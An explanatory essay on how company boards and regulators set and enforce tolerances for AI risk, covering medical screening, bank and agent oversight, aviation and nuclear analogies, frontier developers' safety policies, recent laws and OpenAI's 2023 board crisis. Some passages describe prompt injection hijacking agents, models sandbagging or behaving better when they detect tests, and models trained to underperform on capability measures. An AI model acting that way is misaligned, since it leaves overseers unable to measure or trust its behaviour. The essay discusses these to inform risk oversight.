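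The hospital could instead keep a set of old scans from patients who turned out to be ill, and run the software on them regularly. The set has to be large. With 100 scans, software that really misses 5% of cases would appear to exceed the 7% tolerance about 13% of the time by chance, and software that really misses 10% would appear to meet it about 21% of the time. With 1,000 scans, either mistake would happen less than 1% of the time. The board should specify how many cases the hospital must test as well as the percentage the software may miss. The old scans also need to resemble those of current patients, and the supplier must not have used them to train the software.

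A system can meet the overall tolerance while missing far more cases in one group. If 20 of the 100 ill people belong to one ethnic group, and the system misses four of them and one of the other 80, it misses 5% overall, which is within the 7% tolerance, but 20% of that group. The board could apply the tolerance to each large group separately, though small groups may have too few cases to measure the miss rate reliably.

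As with the payment company's outages, the directors also need to say what happens after a breach. They might require doctors to read every scan themselves until the hospital has found the cause. This would be slow and expensive, so the hospital would need to know beforehand that it had enough doctors.

### What financial regulators ask of boards

Banks face a similar trade-off when they use AI to stop suspicious payments, because a system that catches more fraud usually also blocks more payments from honest customers. Financial regulators have started asking boards to set a risk appetite for AI, but mostly let each institution choose the numbers.

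The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that MAS expects boards and senior managers to set a clear risk appetite, along with policies and procedures. The parts on oversight and risk management systems do not apply until October 2027, and those on capability and AI life cycle controls until October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Institutions can decide how to meet the expectations based on how much AI they use and for what. The guidelines are much looser than MAS's rule on outages, which sets the four-hour limit itself.

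In late 2025, Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds (APRA 2026). It found that their boards were keen on the benefits of AI, but many were still acquiring the technical knowledge to challenge managers about its risks. The boards also relied too much on presentations and summaries from vendors. APRA wants boards to oversee an AI strategy that fits the company's risk appetite, with monitoring and "clearly defined triggers" for acting when AI does not work as expected.

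The Australian companies' own checks were often weak too. Most tested samples only occasionally and few monitored their models continuously, even though a model's performance could deteriorate between tests. Many risk and internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess AI, so they could not give the board much independent assurance. APRA is not adding requirements for now, but it has said it may take enforcement action against companies that fail to control AI risks.

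The FSB (2026) consulted in June on 12 "sound practices" for AI, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported the framework's release in October. The FSB strongly encourages boards and senior managers to use the practices but does not intend them as an international standard. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), still expects them to influence supervisors, and suggests that institutions keep a central inventory of their AI. The FSB did not write the practices to deal with the recent risks from the most capable models, although it thinks some would help.

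### How small permissions add up

In July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator proposed a framework of safeguards for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through other software, such as sending messages or moving money. Agents could face more safety checks before they carry out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). The regulator plans to consult again about agents in 2027.

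The screening system makes one decision about each person, and a doctor follows up the alarms. An agent may take many steps before anyone looks at its work. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work at the Federal Reserve but give only their own views. They calculate the chance of at least one harmful action as

1 − (1 − h)^T

where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps before a person checks. In their main example, an agent takes 12 steps with a 0.4% chance of a financially harmful action at each, which comes to a 4.7% chance overall. With 24 steps it is 9.2%. (They describe the increase as faster than proportional, but by their own formula it is slightly slower.) A company can therefore roughly halve this risk by having someone check the work twice as often.

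The risk per step can also change suddenly, for instance when an attacker hides instructions in a customer's message. In the example, this raises the chance of a harmful action from 0.4% to 18% per step, which makes the chance of at least one over 12 steps 91%. An attack also makes the damage harder to reverse and gives the agent access to more systems. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, attackers targeted only 3% of sessions with customers, but those made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. A board would have learned very little about these worst sessions from the agent's average error rate on ordinary days.

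An agent's permissions also accumulate. An agent that can read customers' accounts, change their bank details and issue refunds can steal money in ways that none of the three permissions would allow alone. Different managers may have granted these permissions, each for a good reason, without anyone considering the combination. In McKinsey's published panel discussion *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, Rich Isenberg, a partner at the firm, said that an agent that approves invoices needs more controls than one that uses an employee's calendar.

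### When agents share a model

Suppose the payment company has 40 agents that each handle 300 refund requests a day and can issue refunds of up to $100 without review. If their mistakes were unrelated, a few agents might overpay on a given day and the company would hardly notice. But they all run on the same model, so a faulty update could make all of them approve every request. The company would pay out up to $1.2 million a day without any agent exceeding its limit.

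In a simulation of a similar problem, Nagaraj and Lee estimate how much money a company would need to cover recoverable losses 99% of the time. A company with one agent needs $2,245. With 256 agents whose faults are unrelated, it needs only $153 per agent, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. If the 256 agents share a model, it needs $782 per agent, or about $200,000 in total instead of $39,000. A board that approved a budget by assuming these agents were independent would have about a fifth of what it needed.

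The company could reduce the danger from a single faulty update by buying models from several suppliers, but this may not eliminate it. Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents using different models can fail together if they respond to one another's behaviour and respond more strongly under stress. One agent's mistake may then lead others to repeat it.

### Separate budgets and hard limits

Nagaraj and Lee treat a risk appetite statement as a description of the set of outcomes a company is willing to accept. They give money, data and compliance separate budgets, because there is no agreed rate at which to exchange a leaked customer record for a dollar. An agent is acceptable only if

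money ≤ B₁, data ≤ B₂, compliance ≤ B₃, and P ≤ ε

The first three terms are the average harm of each kind in the worst 1% of sessions, and B₁, B₂ and B₃ are their budgets. P is the chance that a session causes an irreversible disaster, and ε is a hard limit on that chance. An agent that leaks too much data fails, however much money it saves.

The head of finance would manage the budget for money, the head of information security the budget for data, and the compliance department the third. Only the board or a company-wide risk committee could approve a manager's request to accept more leaks in return for lower costs. The board, its lawyers or a regulator would set the hard limits, which nobody inside the company could trade away.

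A board's decision can depend on how it measures the worst 1% of outcomes. Value at risk, the kind of measure JPMorgan's traders used, shows where the worst cases begin but not how bad they get. In the simulation without any controls, losses in the worst 1% of sessions began at about $17,000 and averaged about $166,000. When Nagaraj and Lee added more human review and better ways to reverse mistakes, the value at risk fell below a budget of $2,500, but the average never did. A board using value at risk could therefore have approved a system that it would have rejected using the average.

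This happens because some losses are irreversible. Suppose that, in a bad period, 59 of every 10,000 sessions include a transfer of at least $50,000 that the company cannot recover. The worst 100 sessions then lose at least $29,500 on average, nearly 12 times the budget, even if the company prevents every other loss. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the company must make such transfers impossible for the agent, for example by sending them through a separate system that requires a person's approval. Their proof assumes that reviewers cannot stop the transfers in time. If reviewers could stop 90% of them, the minimum average loss would drop to about $3,000, close to the budget, without a ban.

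A hard limit can also look much stricter than it is. A limit of one irreversible disaster per 1,000 sessions sounds strict, but a company with a million sessions a year would be accepting 1,000 disasters a year. In the simulation, human review alone still left about 660 disasters.

Nagaraj and Lee chose all these numbers for illustration, and acknowledge that estimating real ones is an unsolved problem. Harmful actions are rare, and attackers change their methods precisely so that past records become a poor guide. An agent may also behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. But a company can adopt the structure without trusting the numbers. The payment company's board might decide that:

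- agents may issue at most $60,000 of unreviewed refunds a day in total, after which the software blocks them;
- agents may send customer records to the wrong person at most five times a quarter;
- no agent may change a shop's bank details.

An auditor can check the last rule by inspecting the agents' permissions and trying to get around them, without estimating any probability. The daily total limits the damage from a shared fault to 5% of the $1.2 million.

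Limits like these may need to change more often than a board meets. Deneen DeFiore, the head of information security at United Airlines, told the McKinsey panel that companies may have to revisit their AI principles weekly or even daily, instead of in a quarterly report. A board that meets eight times a year could let managers tighten the limits at any time but loosen them only with its approval. Managers would probably complain about the delays, so a small committee of directors could handle urgent requests.

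### Bought-in models and unapproved use

A board can set a useful tolerance when the company knows which AI it uses, can test it and can switch it off. But many companies buy their AI from others, often as part of ordinary software. Manjula Talreja, who sits on several boards, told the panel that AI is "embedded in every software now, whether we know it or not".

APRA found that companies often could not see which underlying models or training data their suppliers used, which made it hard to assess the AI independently. Contracts rarely had specific terms on audits, model changes or incident reporting. Some companies depended heavily on a single supplier, and few had tested whether they could switch to another. A board that requires the hospital's doctors or the payment company's staff to take over during a fault has at least partly addressed this dependence.

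Suppose the screening software's supplier releases an update that moves the system from setting A to near setting B. False alarms fall sharply, so the clinics become quieter and staff may well be pleased, but nobody notices that the system is missing twice as many ill people. The hospital could catch this by running its 1,000 old scans through the updated system before accepting it, but only if the contract requires the supplier to announce updates and lets the hospital delay them. A general-purpose agent is harder to test this way because no fixed set of old cases covers everything it might do.

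Singapore's guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Directors therefore have good reason to insist on better contracts. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get them from a very large supplier, and its board must then decide whether to do without the product.

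Employees who use AI without approval are an even harder problem. If a loan officer pastes applications into a personal chatbot account, the bank can't count the chatbot's mistakes or control the customers' data. APRA found that many companies relied mainly on written policies or on detecting misuse afterwards, and lacked technical controls to prevent it. Responsible-use policies are already the most common way to govern AI, so another policy is unlikely to help much. A company can block unapproved tools on its own computers and offer staff an approved one that is good enough to use. But it can't see what staff type into their own phones, so if managers report no unapproved use, directors should ask how they looked for it.

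## Stating a tolerance for severe risks from advanced AI

A hospital sees enough missed illnesses to count them, so its board can set a tolerance and check whether the software meets it. An AI developer's board has no such record for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Aviation and nuclear power also have to control disasters too rare to count, and their regulators have said how rare those disasters should be.

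### Tolerances in aviation and nuclear power

American rules require any failure that would kill several people on a large aircraft to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to comply, puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour, the same figure that applied to the 737 MAX. It sets looser limits for less serious failures, at about one in ten million per flight hour for those that might kill or seriously injure a few people and about one in 100,000 for those that might cause distress or minor injuries.

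The limit applies to each possible failure separately. If an aircraft had 100 potentially catastrophic failures, all exactly at the limit, it could suffer a catastrophic failure about once every ten million hours. Manufacturers must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, and a figure of one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. Boeing misjudged how quickly 737 MAX pilots would respond. Following a law that Congress passed after the crashes, the guidance also stresses that manufacturers should document the response times they expect from pilots.

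Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public, and above 1 in 1,000 for a worker. The draft of its new *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps those limits and describes a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups. The regulator expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

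A bank that stays within its lending limit has done what its board asked, but a nuclear operator that stays below 1 in 10,000 still has a legal duty to reduce the risk further, unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. These boundaries have no legal status, and inspectors use them to decide where to press hardest. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also warns inspectors against long arguments over small refinements to a calculation, because moving an estimate just below a target "does not make an unsafe situation safe".

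An AI developer could not simply copy the nuclear figures. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in a million yearly risk of dying because of it, the plant would kill an average of one person per century. If an AI model imposed the same risk on all eight billion people, it would kill an average of 8,000 a year. Because total deaths depend on how many people are exposed, British inspectors have separate targets for accidents that would harm many people at once.

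In both industries, public authorities chose the numbers. The British numbers originated in a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. In 1986 Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk (Health and Safety Executive, 1992). Company boards still have a role, because the draft principles say that nuclear operators should have their own measures and criteria for risk, which need not match the regulator's.

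### What a tolerance for AI would look like

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt these practices to AI developers. They propose defining a risk tolerance by probability, severity and period, such as a maximum chance per year of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to measure, a developer could describe a scenario and quantify only its probability. Their example is "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This illustrates the form, but the limit would be very lax, since a developer exactly at it would have a 65% chance of enabling at least one such attack over ten years.

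The developer then has to turn the tolerance into something its engineers can test. Suppose a board will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model enables a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The developer's experts estimate that 100 people a year will seriously try to use the model for such an attack, and that each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with the model's full help. Without safeguards, the risk would be about 10% a year. To meet the tolerance, the safeguards can let through at most one attempt in 1,000. If the next model doubles each attacker's chance of success, the safeguards can let through only one in 2,000.

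A developer that sets any two of the risk tolerance, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards also determines the third. Campos and colleagues note that developers currently have few ways to limit the worst risks, so in practice they may have to adjust the model's capability. A board that approved this tolerance might therefore have to hold back a more capable model until the safeguards improved.

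### What AI developers publish

Developers mostly publish capability thresholds. OpenAI, for instance, has one for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if, for several months, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in its models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. If that progress took a year in 2024, the threshold would be about ten weeks.

A developer can test whether a model has reached a capability threshold before anyone comes to harm, and without guessing how many terrorists there are. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such a threshold is only a stand-in for risk. The danger also depends on who can use the model, so one that might be fairly safe in a locked laboratory could be very dangerous as a free download. What attackers already know and how well their targets can defend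 themselves matter too.

Some developers also describe the harm they want to prevent. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, collected these descriptions from 12 companies' safety policies. Beside the regulators' figures, they have an obvious gap:

| Source | Harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation guidance | A failure that kills two or more people, usually destroying the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
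| UK nuclear regulator | The death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain weapons or cyberattacks | None |
| Meta | Named outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams | None |

OpenAI and xAI describe how bad a disaster must be to count as severe, but they do not say what chance of one they would accept. A director could use these descriptions to classify a disaster after it happened, but they would not help the director decide whether to release a model with a 1% chance of causing one.

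### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues did the assessment at SaferAI, which also produced the framework by Campos and colleagues. They divided that framework into 65 criteria and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

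| Company | Overall | Risk tolerance | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 10% or less | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% or less | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 10% or less | 20% |

Anthropic ranked first overall and on governance but scored poorly on risk tolerance, while Meta scored highest on risk tolerance but was fairly weak on governance. A company can apparently describe in detail who makes a decision without saying how much risk that person may accept.

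Within the risk tolerance score, companies did best at describing in words what they would not tolerate, where Meta scored 75%. No company scored above 10% for expressing its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. None documented a process for choosing a tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it. No company stated a measurable target for its safeguards either, such as the share of misuse attempts that may succeed, which the engineers needed in the biological attack example.

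These scores measure documents, so a company with strict private limits would do badly, and one that ignored its detailed promises would do well. Stelling and colleagues also did not judge whether thresholds were strict enough, so a company could earn marks for a precise threshold that was far too high. SaferAI, which chose the standard, had helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its policy. The marks are low partly because the standard is ambitious and modelled on industries with decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more by copying commitments that others had already made.

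The scores describe policies from 2025, and developers revise their policies often. Anthropic, for example, has since replaced the one that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Some revisions removed details a board would need. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that could accelerate AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 pace, but the next version replaced that figure with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final policy, published in August, left the thresholds out. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether xAI dropped them because they were badly chosen or because Grok 4 had exceeded some of them.

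### Measuring risk against what already exists

Several developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to some baseline. In 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did this, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in 2025. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

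There is a reasonable argument against a fixed limit on risk. If anyone can already download one company's model that explains how to make a certain toxin, a second company that withholds the same information protects nobody and may lose customers to the first. The limit could then drive the more careful developers out of the market.

But small additions accumulate. Suppose each new model is 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, and every board considers a 10% increase acceptable. After ten releases, the danger is 2.6 times what it was at the start, although no board approved more than a 10% increase. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. Companies also use different baselines, which makes the problem worse. Some compare a model with human experts, some with their own previous model, and some with competitors' models or an earlier state of the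 world.

European transport regulation has a seemingly similar principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk on the line does not grow, whereas a new AI model adds to those already available. A board could limit this problem by measuring every later model against a baseline fixed at a date, such as what an attacker could do with the tools of January 2024. It could still take a competitor's release into account, but only by openly deciding to exceed its tolerance.

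### What the law requires

Three recent laws make developers say more about severe risks, but none of them says how much risk is acceptable.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, its term for large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code requires each developer to sort every systemic risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and to explain which tiers it considers acceptable. A developer may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria. It must also leave a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this margin should allow for models that improve after testing, tests that don't reveal a model's full abilities, and safeguards that users get around.

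Under the code, a developer has to assign responsibility for owning each risk, monitoring it, providing independent assurance and overseeing the whole process. A board committee or another suitable independent body can provide the oversight. This division of responsibility is close to the three lines model and would be new for many developers. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for having a board committee that oversees risk.

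California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish and follow a policy that gives the thresholds they use to identify such risks and describes how they make sure staff comply. The law lets each company set its own thresholds and decide its board's role. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

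SB 53 therefore partly makes a developer's own safety limits legally binding, which would strengthen an oversight claim against directors who knowingly let managers break one. But like the duty of oversight, it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its limits vague, because it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

New York came closest to limiting the risk itself. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The bill also required developers to make named senior staff responsible for compliance. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislature agreed to replace the ban with disclosure rules modelled on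 California's. The ban would have left judges, rather than developers, to decide what risk was reasonable, probably after a disaster. Developers would therefore have had little idea in advance where the limit was.

### Why the probability is so hard to establish

Suppose a board does state a number, and wants evidence that the chance of a dangerous failure is below 1 in a million each time someone tries to misuse the model. If the true chance is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

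(1 − p)^n

To be 95% confident that a model's chance p of failing a test is below some level, a board needs enough tests that a model failing at that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time. For small p, n tests without a failure put the upper limit on p at about 3/n. A million clean tests would therefore show only that the risk is below about 3 in a million. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about three million clean tests, or about 4.7 million tests in total if the model failed once.

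Aircraft manufacturers have the same problem on a larger scale. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take three billion flight hours, more than eight times what the entire expected 737 MAX fleet would fly in its lifetime, so manufacturers test individual parts instead. If an aircraft crashes only when two independent parts fail in the same hour, and each part fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of a crash is one in ten billion per hour. About 300,000 hours of testing without a failure would be enough to support the figure for each part.

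A developer can do something similar with layers of safeguards. Suppose a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If these failures are independent, only one request in a million gets through, and a few thousand tests of each layer would support that figure. But if the disguised wording that fools the model also fools the filter half the time, one in 2,000 gets through, which is 500 times as many. The Federal Aviation Administration expects manufacturers to look for common causes of this kind, such as a fire that destroys two systems installed side by side. Developers also face attackers who search for wording that defeats both layers.

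Three million tests might be feasible for an AI developer, since software can generate and send the requests. The results would still be hard to interpret. The tests have to resemble what real attackers do, and three million variations on the same ten ideas may provide little more information than ten tests. Someone also has to judge whether each answer would have helped to make a weapon, which may take an expert hours. No developer can test the last steps, in which a person follows the instructions and people die.

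Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Stelling and colleagues cite the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do, and OpenAI tracks it as a separate risk. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those. Only 300,000 of three million clean tests would then be informative, and the strongest claim the developer could make is that the risk is below 1 in 100,000. If the model recognised every test, the results would not show how it behaves the rest of the time.

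Where tests can't measure a risk, developers have to rely on experts, who disagree widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of advanced AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more, and the rest put it lower. They were estimating the risk from the whole technology over an indefinite period, while a board needs an estimate for one model over a year or so. There is little reason to expect experts to agree more on that.

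### What a rough number can still do

The usual reply is that a numerical tolerance can help directors make a better decision even without an accurate probability. Suppose a developer's experts put the yearly chance that a new model causes a catastrophe at anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. If the board's tolerance is 0.001%, even the lowest estimate exceeds it, and the directors can refuse to release the model without resolving the disagreement. If the tolerance is 0.1%, the disagreement matters, and they can ask which test would do most to resolve it. If the tolerance is just "low", the experts may not be able to tell whether they disagree, because each could take the word to mean a different probability.

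A developer that states no number has still accepted some level of risk. Campos and colleagues argue that it does so through its choice of safeguards, in a way that most outsiders cannot see. A stated number also makes it easier to notice when a company relaxes its standards. Employees and journalists would understand what had happened if a board raised its tolerance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but they would find a change from "severe harm" to "significant severe harm" much harder to interpret.

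But stating a guess as a number can make it seem more reliable than it is. Managers who want to release a model may adjust doubtful assumptions until the estimate falls below the tolerance, and directors may not notice. In the example of the biological attack, cutting the number of expected attackers from 100 to 50 would halve the estimated risk, and hardly anyone could prove that 50 was wrong. The nuclear regulator's inspectors treat numerical targets as approximate and take a pessimistic view when an operator only just meets one. A board could be similarly cautious by requiring the estimate to be at most a tenth of the tolerance, unless the evidence was unusually good.

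Aviation regulators sometimes set safety requirements without using probabilities. Emergency exits and similar equipment have to work in so many kinds of evacuation that, according to the Federal Aviation Administration, "the probability cannot be determined". The agency instead requires particular design features or demonstrations that the equipment is reliable. An AI developer's board could similarly require that no anonymous customer can use a model that passes a certain test of biological expertise, or that two people must approve any copying of the model's files. An auditor could check either rule, as with hard limits on AI agents.

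British nuclear operators also have to plan for accidents they calculate to be very unlikely. The Office for Nuclear Regulation says they should not dismiss a scenario because of its low frequency alone, and should work out how they would bring the accident under control. Directors who don't trust a 1 in 10,000 estimate can still ask what the company would do in the first hour after learning that someone had used its model in an attack, and whether it has rehearsed its response.

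A model could be just inside a developer's separate tolerances for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control and still be too dangerous overall. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' policies often don't specify how to combine risks, or leave it implicit. The simplest rule is that a model fails if it exceeds any one tolerance. A board could then make each tolerance strict enough that their sum was still acceptable. If it would accept a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and had identified ten dangers, it could allow 1 in 100,000 a year for each, though this would leave no allowance for unidentified dangers.

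### The search for a common yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit that all developers would share. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki wanted the industry to use perplexity as its common measure. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argued for limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" while continuing to build smarter models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up.

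Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4, which means that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreed limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers could not go below without the required safeguards.

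A perplexity limit would have practical advantages over most capability thresholds. A developer can calculate perplexity quickly, without experts to grade the answers, and can often forecast it before paying for a large training run. Boards at different companies would use the same measure, so one could check whether its rivals were keeping to the limit. That could make it easier for companies to slow down together.

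Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Two models might predict text equally well, but the one with more of this practice could be far better at breaking into a computer network. If the only limit were on perplexity, a developer that had reached it could keep making its model more dangerous through practice. The developer could also train the model to do worse on the test passages, to make it look less capable than it was.

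Kaplan's objections carry some weight because he helped show in 2020 how predictably this kind of measure improves as models grow. Perplexity is also hard to use for a limit set relative to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even small language models of the time, which were less capable than people at most other things. Someone would therefore have to decide separately what perplexity corresponds to a dangerous lead over humans.

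Even a perfect measure of capability would not amount to a risk tolerance. A limit on perplexity is like a limit on the size of nuclear reactors. Such a limit may make disasters less likely or less severe, and it is much easier to check than a probability, but someone still has to decide how safe a reactor of the permitted size must be. For an AI developer's board, the hard question would be which safeguards are good enough for the next increase in capability, and the answer depends on how much risk remains once they are in place.

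### Who may accept the risk

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through "democratically legitimate processes", as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. The people who would be harmed could then influence the decision, at least through their votes, and developers would compete under the same limit. Having a regulator set the tolerance would also remove the bias that limited liability creates, since a regulator does not answer to the company's shareholders.

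Regulators would face the same shortage of evidence as boards, though, and they usually know less about the models. They may also be slow. The aviation figures go back to the Concorde programme, so regulators have had half a century to find out how well those figures work. A British regulator can plausibly act for people who live near a British power station, but an American regulator has no mandate from people in Brazil or India, who could die in the same AI disaster. International agreement would help, but it would take even longer.

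Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to set and publish their own tolerances. To make this more than a private decision, they say developers should also consult the public, ask regulators for guidance, and justify any large departure from the levels of risk that other industries accept. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels that represent different groups in society. A board that followed this advice would still lack the authority to accept a risk on everyone's behalf, but it would have heard from some of the people it was exposing to that risk. People might come to see a company's tolerance as official permission, especially if legislators later copied it into law because nobody had proposed another. A board could reduce that danger by calling its tolerance provisional and naming the public body it thinks should set a replacement.

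On 12 November 2026, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. If they won, the companies' directors would no longer have to decide how much severe risk from new models to accept.

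The moral argument for a demand like this is serious. Nobody has agreed to the risk, nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, and the companies themselves say the danger is real. NIST's voluntary framework also calls for a halt in such cases. The main reply is that stopping has drawbacks too. Altman and Brockman point to benefits such as new treatments for diseases and better defences against cyberattacks. Also, a court in California could not stop developers in China. These replies are stronger against a permanent halt than against a delay of a year or two, because most of the benefits would still arrive after a delay.

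Whatever the court decides, the suit gives boards another reason to avoid numbers. A developer that publishes a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 for a catastrophe gives future plaintiffs a figure to quote, while a competitor that promises only to keep risks "low" does not. Legislators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to publish an estimate and a tolerance in the same form.

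## Whether the boards of AI developers can enforce a limit

If a profitable model exceeds the risk tolerance its developer has published, the board has to stop it. To do so, directors need some information from sources other than the managers they oversee, the power to halt a release, and some protection against being replaced by people who don't want to wait. In November 2023, OpenAI's board lost the best-known conflict between an AI developer's board and its chief executive.

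### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and its six directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. On 17 November, four of them dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made its job harder, but they gave no examples.

Helen Toner, one of the four OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. Altman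 has said he strongly disagrees with her account. If she is right, the board could not have enforced a risk limit even if it had set one.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the decision lasted only four days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, signed the letter too. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an employee revolt and "huge pressure from investors". Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

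The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of its findings. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old directors had not expected to destabilise the company. OpenAI did not publish the full evidence, and the directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

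Nobody accused Altman of exceeding a safety limit, so the crisis did not test whether a board could enforce one. But it did show that a board's strongest legal power may achieve little when a company depends on staff who can leave together and on an investor who can hire them. The directors also made their position worse by explaining so little. If they had been able to name a published limit and show that managers had broken it, employees would at least have had something specific to judge, though some might still have put their shares first.

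### What OpenAI's safety committee can do

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company but appoints and can remove all its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met conditions, many of which concern the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

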